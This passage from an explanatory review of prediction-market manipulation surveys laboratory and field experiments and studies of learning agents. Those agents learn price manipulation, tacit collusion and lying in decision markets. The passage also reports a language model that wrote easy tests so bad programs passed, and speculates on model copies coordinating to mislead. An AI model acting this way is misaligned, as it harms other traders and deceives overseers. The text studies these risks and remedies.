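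The manipulators did more to make the price uninformative than to make it point to the wrong answer. In one period, a manipulator took part in 82 per cent of the trades by accepting other people's offers both to buy and to sell, which kept the price flat. Overall, manipulators took part in 57 per cent of trades but posted only 22 per cent of the offers, so the balance of offers was still a clue to the answer. The forecasters who earned the most relied on that balance and largely ignored the price. An LMSR market has no queue of standing offers, so its readers would not have this second source of information.

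Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each treatment, so every manipulated period involved the same eight ordinary traders. Four people took turns as the manipulator. The effect is large, but a different group of traders might have coped better with the manipulation.

### Suspicion without manipulation

A price can also become less useful because people stop believing it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied this in 14 sessions, each with eight traders and four managers. Only one of three possible states of the world was true, and each state had a contract that paid 10 points if it was the true one. Half the traders learned that one of the two false states was false, and the other half learned that the second was false.

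The managers saw the trading prices and then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it didn't, and gained 100 if the vote left things as they were. In some periods, two of the traders were manipulators, who received 1,000 points if the managers chose the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a period had manipulators. In the rest, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance it did.

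The payoffs in the two right-hand columns of the table follow from the vote shares and price rankings that Choo and colleagues report. They report the other payoffs directly.

| | No manipulators, and everyone knew | No manipulators, but nobody could be sure | Manipulators, and everyone knew | Manipulators, but nobody could be sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
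| Managers voted with the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Managers chose the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |
| Average payoff from managers' votes | 312 | 237 | 78 | 78 |
| Average payoff from always following the highest price | 343 | 374 | 200 | 143 |

The markets in the second column had no manipulators, and their prices ranked the true state first as often as prices in markets where everyone knew there were none. But managers who only suspected manipulation gave up more than a third of what they could have earned by trusting the price.

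With manipulators present, the managers' votes earned less than the 100 points they would have got by ignoring the market and keeping the existing policy. Many voted against the market, including 30 per cent of those who knew manipulators were active. Caution cannot explain the low earnings, since a cautious manager would have voted for the existing policy. The managers could have used the prices more selectively, because when the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it pointed to the true state in 25 of 28 manipulated markets.

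In 5 of the 14 sessions, managers would have done better in the manipulated periods by keeping the existing policy than by always voting with the highest price.

People may distrust markets more than the evidence justifies. Choo and colleagues cite experiments by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu that compared markets with group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead. The markets performed better, but participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

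In Choo and colleagues' experiment, contracts paid according to the true state, whatever the managers decided. The manipulators therefore had an incentive outside the market, but the experiment did not cover a separate problem in decision markets, where a trader can escape a loss by getting the operator to cancel a trade.

### Why the laboratory results differ

One explanation is the size of the reward compared with the cost of earning it. In the two earlier experiments, manipulators received a bonus on top of their trading profits, so distorting the price could cost them money. Deck and colleagues removed that cost. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, manipulators did keep their trading results, but they started with cash and contracts worth only 250 points and stood to gain 1,400 more points from the policy they wanted than from the right one. They earned 605 points on average when everyone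 knew about them and 667 when nobody could be sure. They would have earned 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen the right policy.

It also matters whether the other traders could predict which way manipulators would push the price. In the 2006 experiment the push was always upward, so the other traders could allow for it. In the two later experiments, the direction depended on what the manipulators knew, so traders who were told that manipulators were present still didn't know which price to distrust. The announcement raised the share of markets that ranked the true state first only from 68 to 75 per cent.

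Hanson and Oprea argue that unpredictable manipulation can improve accuracy by giving informed traders more to win. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, however, the manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 per cent of their periods, although they had no reason to seek one, and the ordinary traders lost 9 per cent of their money on average. A robot trader in an experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz also made money by buying early and selling late, whatever the price. Neither result refutes the argument, because Deck and colleagues' traders had no way to acquire better information, and their manipulator already knew the answer.

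A third difference is how well the markets worked without manipulators. Hanson, Oprea and Porter took their design from a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, whose markets appeared to combine the traders' information. According to Deck and colleagues, the 2006 markets also did this when there were no manipulators. But *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a much larger attempt to replicate the key 1988 findings mostly failed. If prices contain little information to begin with, manipulators can't make them much less informative, so finding no harm would be weak evidence that the market resists manipulation. Choo and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate contract for each state, and their unmanipulated prices were nearly always right.

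These experiments differ in several respects, so they don't show how much each difference contributes to the results. Measuring the effect of the bonus, for example, would require a further experiment that varied only the bonus.

### Earlier evidence from real markets

Before 2025, most field evidence suggested that the effects of manipulation wear off quickly. Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century, and made 15 trades in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election. They concluded that prices usually moved at first but soon returned to near their earlier levels. Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, a political party urged its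 supporters to push up its price on a prediction market, but this worked only briefly.

Historical cases are hard to interpret because nobody knows how the price would have moved without the manipulator. Trading records also don't establish what a trader intended. Rothschild and Sethi describe their evidence about the large trader in Intrade's 2012 market as only "suggestive of manipulation". Camerer's experiment and Rhode and Strumpf's trades avoid both problems, but Camerer used a racetrack, which is a special case, and Rhode and Strumpf's 15 trades are too few to measure an effect that lasts for weeks.

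### Random trades in 817 markets

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website where users create markets on almost any question. An automated market maker sets the prices, using a different formula from the LMSR. At the time, users traded in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. The site publishes rankings of the most successful traders. Its prices are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 40 per cent happen about 40 per cent of the time.

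Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes shares until the Yes price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought No shares until the Yes price fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups must come from their trades and not from news.

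The table shows the difference in average price between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down.

| Time since the trade | Difference (percentage points) | Share of the push reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0 |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Most of the reversal in the first month came in the first week. Some of the apparent reversal by day 60 arose because 46 markets had already closed and paid out. In the markets still open, the difference was 5.9 points, so traders had undone only 41 per cent of the push. The estimates become less precise as news accumulates. At 60 days the standard error is 1.35 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8 points and is very unlikely to be zero.

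These results could have occurred even if the trades fooled no one. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 risk-averse traders with widely different beliefs undid only about 40 per cent of a five-point push, even though none of them changed their mind. Each had limited money and stopped trading before the price had fully recovered. When the simulated traders also treated the price as evidence, they undid less of the push, and when they adopted the price as their belief, they undid none of it. A real trader could reasonably give an unexplained rise some weight, because most people who buy presumably have a reason.

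Traders also had very little to gain by correcting these prices. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where pushing the price would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, or two dollars. In a market near 50 per cent, someone who was certain that the old price was right could expect to gain at most about ten cents by restoring it. Small errors cost a trader very little in these markets, as in the LMSR, so correcting them also earns very little.

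Some markets resisted better than others. The next table gives the difference between the two groups after a week, so a smaller number means more resistance. For trading volume and the numbers of comments and traders, it compares markets above and below the median. The p-value is the probability of finding a contrast at least this large if the feature made no difference.

| Feature of the market | With the feature, or more of it | Without it, or less | p-value |
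|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |

All five contrasts go in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts. Metaculus gives traders a probability that the manipulator has not touched, and more people can react in a busy market. But only the first contrast is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Rasooly and Rozzi also did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may resist manipulation for some other reason, such as the kind of question being traded. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, only 37 per cent of the manipulator's price change had disappeared after a week.

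Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, less a 5 per cent fee. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the price up or down by four points in 110 of these markets, at an average cost of 15.72 dollars. The initial eight-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down shrank but remained on each of the next six days, after which Manifold suspended most of the markets. The effect seemed to fade faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, prices reversed 43 per cent of the push with real money and 51 per cent with play money, so the currency probably made little difference.

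Rasooly and Rozzi attribute part of the contrast with Camerer's result to the setting. Races are frequent, so bettors tend to agree on what the odds should be, and the result of each race is known within minutes. Camerer also withdrew his bets, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place. The size of the price change may matter too. A five-point change is small enough to look like ordinary trading, and they suspect that a very large one would be less convincing.

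It is unclear how far the result extends to the biggest exchanges. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a manipulated price change of the same size might last longer there, because reversing it would cost more and other traders might think that anyone spending so much must know something. But their comparison of busy and quiet markets gives some reason to expect the opposite. Manifold has many bots that look for mispriced markets, so the traders who failed to correct these prices were not all human.

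### What counts as successful manipulation?

Rasooly and Rozzi measured whether the price moved, not whether the forecast became less accurate. Because they chose the direction of each push at random, its effect on accuracy is easy to estimate. A random error of five percentage points raises a forecast's expected squared error by 0.05², or 0.0025. For comparison, always forecasting 50 per cent gives a squared error of 0.25. After 60 days, each group's prices were about 2.8 points from where they would have been, an increase in expected squared error of about 0.0008. A manipulator can therefore have a lasting effect on prices that would barely show in a site's accuracy record.

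The same five points can change a decision. Suppose a company will build whichever of two products has the higher price in a prediction market on its success, and the correct prices are 0.76 for A and 0.80 for B. Pushing A up to 0.81 makes the company choose the worse product and lowers its chance of success by four points. If A's correct price were 0.70, the company would still choose B after the same push. The random trades on Manifold cannot show how often manipulation would change a decision, because a real manipulator would look for the close cases.

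In the laboratory, too, accurate prices and good decisions did not always go together. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, manipulators left the price with almost no information for anyone, but only the novices did worse than guessing. In Choo and colleagues' markets without manipulators, mere suspicion of manipulation lowered the share of right decisions from 93 to 76 per cent. Prices still pointed to the true state as often as before, so checking them alone would not have revealed the problem.

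## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning discover manipulation?

The manipulators in the laboratory knew that the experimenters were paying them to manipulate the market. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to do the same when its developer has asked only for profit, because training reinforces whichever trades earned more money, whether the agent corrected a price or distorted it first.

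Many of these agents estimate what each possible trade is worth with a rule of this form:

value of a trade = payment now + γ × value of the best trade next time

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payments count. With γ = 0, the agent is a myopic trader, and the LMSR makes honest reporting its best policy. A higher γ can make withholding information the better choice. In the market on whether two coins both land heads, Alice earns 28.8 dollars by honestly reporting tails at once, or 34.7 dollars by waiting for Bob if he infers nothing from her silence. An agent in her place should wait whenever γ is above 0.83, and values near 0.99 are common.

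Even when an agent has an incentive to manipulate, it has to find the profitable sequence of trades by trial and error, usually in noisy data.

### Profit from price impact alone

In early experiments, researchers gave the programs some help. In 2016, Enrique Martínez-Miranda and colleagues defined the manipulative actions in advance, and their agent learned only when to use them. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta reported that a genetic algorithm had found a pump-and-dump strategy (buying to drive the price up, then selling) in a simulated market with trend-following traders.

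Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave their agent only the time, the current price and its own holdings. It traded one asset for 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares. No other traders appear in the model. A purchase of size v changes the price as follows:

new price = old price + θv^δ + noise

A sale lowers the price by the same formula. A buyer pays the old price plus κv per share, and a seller receives the old price minus κv. With δ = 0.1, as in the paper, a trade 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far.

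This allows a trader to push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once without pushing it all the way back down. Suppose the trader buys v shares in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 20v in the last. The expected profit is

210θv^1.1 − 420κv²

The first term is the gain from pushing up the price of shares the trader already holds, and the second is the cost of trading. With θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the highest profit is only 0.0005, reached when v is about 0.07. If a trade's effect on the price were proportional to its size, every round trip would lose money at these settings.

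Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent on 500 simulated trading periods. They compared it with a method that was given the correct equations but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases before calculating a strategy. The table shows the average profit in 1,000 new simulations, in units of 0.0001. Volatility is the size of the random price change in each step.

| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
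|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan with two trade sizes, true values known | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Numerical optimiser, true values known | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Optimiser with estimates from 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Optimiser with estimates from 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent, 500 periods | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The agent did better than the model-based method at every level of volatility when both had the same amount of data. The model-based method's large losses probably came from underestimating the trading cost, which would make the optimiser trade far too much. With ten times the agent's data, the model-based method did better at low volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that the agent still did better at intermediate volatility, but the evidence is weak because the gap is 4 units and the agent's average alone has a standard error of 2.4.

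At high volatility, no method made a profit statistically distinguishable from zero. This setting is the most realistic, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the price of Microsoft shares. If the agent's true expected profit there were the same 5 units as in calmer markets, it would take about 30,000 simulations for the average profit to reach twice its standard error.

The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the end, but this is weak evidence of foresight. The printed formula for its reward counts money spent on shares as a gain, and Tsaknaki and colleagues say the agent bought because buying maximised its immediate reward. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first. Either order can be profitable in this model, and the rules required the agent to close its position. So the agent mainly learned to keep its trades small enough to be profitable.

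A second study from 2026 adds many other traders. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one large trader among 20,000 small ones, who were more likely to buy after the price had risen over the previous five days. Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network to control the large trader. They used evolutionary search, which tries many variations of the network and builds on those that finish with the most money. This isn't reinforcement learning, but it also selects for total profit.

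The network learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 days. It bought heavily for 26 days, then placed buy and sell orders together for 38 days, which pushes the price up in this model. It sold over the next 130 days, then waited 28 days for the price to recover. Over 2,000 trading days it earned 37.7 per cent on average, or about 4 per cent a year.

The herd of small traders had little effect on the price cycles. In a simplified version of the model, removing their demand reduced the size of the price swings only from 2.27 to 2.17 per cent. This result doesn't show whether the large trader would still make money without them. The cycles depended on the assumption that price changes grow with the square root of demand. When Zhou and colleagues made price changes proportional to demand, the sustained cycles disappeared.

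Neither strategy would work in an LMSR, where a trader who buys shares and sells them back earns nothing if no one else trades in between, whether the shares are sold in one trade or in twenty. An agent there can profit from a false price only if another trader responds to it. The results may be more relevant to order-book exchanges. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite studies of financial markets in which large trades move prices less than proportionally, but a strategy with such small profits would also have to cover fees.

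### Learning to hold back

When several agents learn in the same market, they may learn to withhold information. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which informed speculators trade alongside people who trade at random, long-term investors and a market maker. Each speculator is a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the table after seeing the result.

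Informed traders who compete reduce each other's profits. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, two informed traders who acted as one would share 100 dollars instead of 94, but the price would remove only half of the uncertainty about the contract's value instead of two-thirds.

The Q-learning programs often reached this kind of outcome without communicating. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that they earned more than they would have by competing when there was either little or a lot of random trading, but not in between. With little random trading, they learned to hold back while the price stayed within certain limits and to trade aggressively once it crossed them. Because there was little random trading, crossing a limit was a fairly reliable sign that one of the programs had traded too much, so the threat of retaliation deterred them all from doing so.

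When there was a lot of random trading, the high profits came from a learning error. Aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs then avoided them even though they were profitable on average. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence".

Researchers disagree about how often the high prices set by pricing algorithms reflect real collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites several studies that trace these prices to the learning process, and one in which more advanced agents settled closer to the competitive outcome. That paper and *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) therefore look for both high profits and behaviour that would sustain collusion, such as punishment.

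Two traders alone in an LMSR market have less reason to collude, but the learning error could occur in any market with uncertain results. An agent that correctly moves the price from 0.50 to 0.75, with b = 100, still loses 69.3 dollars a quarter of the time. If it loses early in training, it may stop making the trade. It would then appear to be withholding information, although withholding earned it nothing.

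### Planning agents and trend followers

The Q-learning programs in the collusion study reacted to past results. A second project by the same three economists used programs with a planning module, which predicts how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains investors who buy when the price rises and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct the price.

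After good news about an asset, the planning programs bought until its price was above its true value. The trend followers bought too, and the planning programs then sold to them as the price fell back. According to Goldstein, the simpler reactive programs did not trade this way. Dou reports that the programs learned the strategy when trend-following was strong, again without communicating.

This is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others do. If no bubble forms, the speculators have little way to punish one that broke the arrangement. Dou reports that the programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate version of the price limits from the first study.

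This strategy could work in an LMSR, unlike trying to profit from price impact alone, because the money comes from other traders. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.50, the market opens at that price, and b = 100. Alice has no private information. She raises the price to 0.60, Bob follows the trend and raises it to 0.70, and Alice moves it back to 0.50. She expects to lose 2.0 dollars on her first trade and gain 8.7 dollars on her second. Her total expected profit of 6.7 dollars equals Bob's expected loss.

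If Bob recognises the trick, he can move the price from 0.60 back to 0.50, which leaves Alice with her 2.0-dollar loss. If he always either corrects the price or follows the trend, she profits as long as he follows the trend more than 23 per cent of the time. Two manipulators would also face the problem Dou describes, since only the first to correct the price of 0.70 would earn the 8.7 dollars.

An agent would also need enough data to learn the strategy. Even if Bob always follows the trend, Alice loses 15.4 dollars when the event happens and gains 28.8 dollars when it doesn't, so her average profit would reach twice its standard error only after about 44 such markets. That is a modest number for a simulation, but an agent learning in real markets that take months to settle would need a long time to trade in that many.

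The result depends on trend followers who keep making the same mistake. In the equilibrium models of earlier sections, by contrast, Bob knows how often Alice misleads him and discounts her price accordingly. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents avoid a common worry about human experiments, because the programs can't distinguish the laboratory from a real market. But the researchers choose the other traders in the simulation, and an agent that learns to exploit a fixed trading rule may find nobody in a real market who follows it.

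### Agents trained inside decision markets

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) trained agents using payments from a logarithmic market scoring rule. A decision maker chooses between two urns. In a good urn, two-thirds of the balls are red, compared with one-third in a bad urn. Each agent draws a ball from one of the urns, sees the current forecasts for both, and replaces them with its own. The decision maker then picks an urn, finds out whether it is good, and pays the agents for their changes to that urn's forecast.

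In one set of simulations, the decision maker chose the urn with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other urn 10 per cent, and divided each payment by the probability of the choice. In theory, honesty is best for an agent that reports only once under these rules, and the agents learned to report almost exactly what Bayes' rule implies. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents with one ball each performed about as well as a single agent that saw all the balls.

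Wang and Pfeiffer then had the decision maker always choose the urn with the higher forecast. A lone agent could now gain by lying, but in most runs it still learned to be honest. In other runs, it learned to lower the forecast for the other urn after drawing a red ball. It never learned the corresponding lie after a blue ball, although that lie could also be profitable.

An example shows why one lie is easier to learn. Suppose the forecasts are 0.50 for the first urn and 0.70 for the second, with b = 100. A red ball from the first urn raises its probability to 0.67, so the agent only has to lower the second urn's forecast from 0.70 to just below 0.67. The decision maker then picks the first urn, and the agent expects to earn 5.7 dollars instead of nothing. A blue ball lowers the first urn's probability to 0.33. To earn the same 5.7 dollars, the agent must lower the second urn's forecast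 below 0.33, which is ten times as far on the log-odds scale that the agents use. If it stops at 0.50, the decision maker still picks the second urn, and the agent expects to lose 8.2 dollars. The training method improves an agent's strategy through small changes, and after a blue ball, small changes toward the lie reduce the agent's expected earnings until the forecast falls below 0.33.

An agent may therefore remain honest because its training never reached a profitable lie, and a different training method might find one.

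With three agents and no lottery, the first agent used a different strategy. It raised its forecasts for both urns above what the evidence justified, and the later agents corrected them. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that the first agent had learned that the decision maker would pick the urn with the higher forecast. The later agents' evidence influences that choice, so the chosen urn is good more often than the first agent's evidence alone suggests.

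Suppose each urn is equally likely to be good or bad, but the chosen urn is good 65 per cent of the time. A first agent that had seen no ball could raise both forecasts from 0.50 to 0.65 and expect to earn 4.6 dollars. Under the lottery with scaled payments, both forecasts would count in full, and the agent would lose 9.4 dollars on average with the same reports.

In these simulations, the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the lottery, and the decisions were about as good. The distortion mainly affected how the agents shared the payments, with the first agent receiving much more than the others. It would also have misled anyone who acted on the forecasts before the last agent reported.

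Agents also learned successfully under the method that pays traders to forecast the decision maker's private signal instead of the outcome. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, three agents learned to make these forecasts while the decision maker learned how to use them. After about five million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a Bayesian model that saw every signal.

In both sets of decision-market simulations, each agent reports only once per round, so it can't mislead the others and then profit from correcting the price. None of the experiments described here trains agents to trade repeatedly in an LMSR, so none shows whether training would lead them to bluff there. The three-trade markets from earlier sections would make a good test. An agent in Alice's place should learn to wait when the signals are two independent coins, and to trade at once when they are conditionally independent.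 An agent that waited in both markets would probably have learned to avoid trading in general rather than to wait strategically.

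## Can market rules or training remove the incentive to mislead?

An LMSR trader who withholds information or bluffs can profit from it only by trading again later. The simplest remedy is to allow each participant only one trade. The one-trade proof then applies, so traders do best by setting the price to their honest belief, regardless of how their signals are related.

Ban shows how a payment rule can remove the incentive to trade more than once. The market scores every trade as usual but pays each trader only the lowest of their scores, so a second trade can lower the trader's payment but never raise it.

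The price may still be slow to reflect what traders know. In the market on whether two coins both land heads, Alice earns more by trading after Bob, so if she can choose when to make her only trade, she waits. A fixed order would prevent this, but the price would not reflect anything she learned after her turn.

### One owner, several accounts

Suppose Alice owns two accounts in the coin market, with b = 100, and Bob thinks they belong to different people. Her coin shows tails, but she uses her first account to pretend it shows heads, moving the price from 0.25 to 0.50 and losing 40.5 dollars. If Bob has heads, he concludes that both coins do, and with 391 dollars he can push the price to 0.99. Alice then uses her second account to move it to 0 and gains 460.5 dollars. Bob has heads half the time, so she expects to earn about 190 dollars in total, compared with 28.8 dollars if she trades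 honestly. The one-trade rule even makes her bluff more convincing, because Bob has good reason to trust someone who can't trade again.

Ban's payment rule also requires the operator to verify identities, because the operator could otherwise lose heavily to a trader with many accounts. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.50, and a trader repeatedly uses one account to move the price from 0.50 to 0.25 and a new account each time to move it back. If the event happens, the first account pays for only one of its losses, while every new account keeps its gain. If it doesn't happen, the new accounts all lose and the first account collects only one gain. Each round after the first still earns the trader 14.4 dollars on average, with no limit on the number of rounds.

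Extra accounts that trade one after another do no harm in an LMSR, because the payments for their consecutive moves add up to the payment for a single combined move. Fortnow and Sami designed a market for traders with small budgets that keeps this protection. For example, a trader who deposits a quarter of the largest possible loss moves the price a quarter of the way to their stated belief and receives a quarter of the usual payment. A trader never gains by splitting the deposit among accounts that trade in a row. The protection may fail if the accounts trade before and after an honest trader, and Fortnow and Sami think this weakness is unavoidable.

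Copies of one AI model could cause the same problem without a common owner. The LessWrong post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes a model that seeks reward only in its current training episode from one that seeks it for a wider "self", such as all models with the same weights. If copies trading for different customers sought profit for all the copies, one could take a loss to mislead Bob and another could collect the gain. An exchange would not detect this by checking ownership. The post only discusses which motivation is more likely, so it is not evidence that trading agents behave this way.

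### Payments that make timing and influence irrelevant

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, try to do without limits on trading. They call a market strategy-proof if honesty is each trader's best plan even when others are dishonest. In their model, each trader has a private estimate, picks up a public one from prices and conversation, and merges the two by a fixed personal rule. They show that an ordinary market scoring rule then needs three conditions for honesty:

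- Traders act in an order set in advance.
- Each trades once and influences the others only through that trade.
- Each expects that taking account of other people's information won't lower their own payment.

Their example is a market on whether a company will release some software in March or June. With b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50 for March, a trader who thinks March has a probability of 0.40 earns 2.0 dollars on average by trading first, but 19.2 dollars by waiting until a colleague has raised the price to 0.70. A trader who may trade twice can earn more by bluffing. Raising the price to 0.51 loses the trader 0.4 dollars on average but persuades the colleague to raise it to 0.80, and the trader then earns 38.2 dollars on average by correcting it. The last condition fails when traders think others are badly informed, because they then ignore the public estimate and enter their private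 one.

The example probably overstates the gain from waiting, because the first trader still believes 0.40 after watching a colleague push the price to 0.70. A trader who used Bayes' rule would learn something from that price.

Ghoneim and Williamson remove the conditions by changing what the market subtracts from each trader's score. Traders report both a private estimate and a final belief, and the price follows the final beliefs. The market counts only a trader's last report and pays

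score of the trader's final belief − score of a comparison forecast

The market now scores the trader against whichever of the other traders' private estimates lies farthest from the trader's final belief, instead of against the previous price. Waiting can't produce a better comparison because it doesn't matter when that estimate was reported, and bluffing can't because private estimates don't depend on what other people say. To remove the last condition, the market also scores the trader's own private estimate this way and pays the larger amount.

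These payments no longer cancel from one trader to the next, so the operator's possible loss grows with the number of traders. With b = 100 and forecasts limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, the operator could owe each trader $459.50, or $9,190 in total to twenty traders. The operator of an ordinary market that opened at 0.50 would lose less than $70 in total. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that the conditions can't be dropped without risking a loss this large.

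The full version has a flaw that the proof doesn't cover, because the proof treats each of a trader's two reports separately. The market pays the larger amount after the outcome is known, so a trader who knows nothing can report 0.99 as a final belief and 0.01 as a private estimate. If everyone else's private estimate is 0.50, this trader collects 68.3 dollars whatever the outcome.

Without that last step, anyone with two accounts can still exploit the design. A trader's private estimate then doesn't affect their own payment, so a second account can report 0.01 at no cost. The first account, honestly reporting 0.70, then expects to earn 261.6 dollars instead of the 8.2 dollars it would earn against an estimate of 0.50.

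### Stakes that fall over time

A cheaper approach is to make waiting expensive. Ban's preferred remedy lowers b with each new forecast and pays

b(now) ln(new) − b(before) ln(old)

where b(before) is the value of b when the old forecast was made. Alice then has more at stake on her first price than on any later correction.

How fast b must fall depends on how the traders' errors are related. Suppose Alice's and Bob's errors are equally large and normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the market opens with no useful forecast. Ban's condition then simplifies to

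b at Alice's first trade / b at Bob's trade ≥ 1 / (2(1 + ρ))

If the correlation is −0.5 or higher, b does not have to fall. At −0.75 it has to halve, at −0.9 it has to fall to a fifth, and at −1 no reduction is enough.

A steep enough fall in b discourages a bluff whether Alice returns under her own name or another, so the operator doesn't have to know who owns which account. However, the operator has to guess the correlation, and too steep a fall leaves little reward for late information. Once b has dropped from 100 to 20, a trader who corrects the price from 0.50 to 0.75 expects to earn only 2.6 dollars instead of 13.1. Ban therefore suggests resetting b at unannounced times.

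The formula also pays people for repeating the current price. If b falls from 100 to 90 while the price stays at 0.50, whoever repeats that price collects 6.9 dollars regardless of the outcome. Ban considers this a minor defect because the operator's expected loss still has a limit. But a program with many accounts could take much of the subsidy before informed traders arrive.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

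All these payments require somebody to observe the outcome. People may never be able to observe whether a policy caused a particular change, and some forecasts are about events too far in the future for anyone to wait for payment. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays traders according to a later forecast instead.

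Each trader makes one forecast, after which a lottery ends the market with a small probability. The last k traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives

b Σ rᵢ ln(newᵢ / oldᵢ)

where r is the final forecast and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. In terms of shares, a Yes share pays the final price of Yes instead of one dollar or nothing. A trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.75 with b = 100 earns 29.6 dollars if the market ends at 0.90.

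If Alice is honest and later traders believe her, she expects the final forecast to equal her own belief on average, because she can't predict which way later signals will move it. But she might gain by misleading the final trader. The formula pays most when forecasts agree and are close to 0 or 1, so she would like everyone to be more certain than the evidence justifies. Her influence on the final forecast shrinks as more people with independent signals trade after her. The last k traders receive a flat fee, so the market never scores her against someone too close behind her. Since the ending is random, she can't tell in advance whether she will be among the last k.

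Srinivasan and colleagues prove that truthful trading is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if k is large enough. If every signal is right 80 per cent of the time, their formula gives a k of 6. If some signals are right 60 per cent of the time and others 90 per cent, it gives 301, because the formula allows for a case where the strongest signal is misleading and only the weakest signals can correct it. The formula gives a number of traders that is certain to be enough, but fewer might also work.

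The proof also assumes risk-neutral traders with a common prior and conditionally independent signals. Those assumptions already make immediate honesty an equilibrium in an ordinary LMSR market, so this design does not fix markets where withholding is profitable. Its advantage is that it works without an outcome. It is also fairly cheap, since a market that opens at 0.50 with b = 100 can lose at most 69.3 dollars plus the flat fees.

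Without an outcome, however, nothing outside the market corrects a shared mistake or lie. If all traders swapped the meanings of Yes and No in a market that opened at 0.50, they would earn exactly as much as by being honest. If they all repeated the same forecast, they would earn nothing. Copies of one model may also make correlated errors, which scoring against the final forecast would reward. Someone whose second account happened to trade last could use it to report 0.99 and collect 39.4 dollars on the first account's move from 0.50 to 0.75, whatever the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an operator with k trusted forecasters could have them trade last, which would prevent this.

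### Training agents on one trade at a time

An operator who trains its own agents can change what they learn instead of changing the market's payment rule. If the operator sets the discount factor to 0, each trade earns credit only for its own payment, so the opening move of a bluff counts only as a loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a general method of this kind called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent's reward for each step is the immediate payoff plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, and the agent gets no credit for what actually happens later. An LMSR trader might not need the overseer, since the payment for a single trade already favours honesty. But an overseer could reward choices that this payment doesn't cover, such as saving cash to trade on a bigger pricing error later.

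Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, none of which involved trading. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its score depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. With MONA, its scores were lower, but its programs did better on separate tests.

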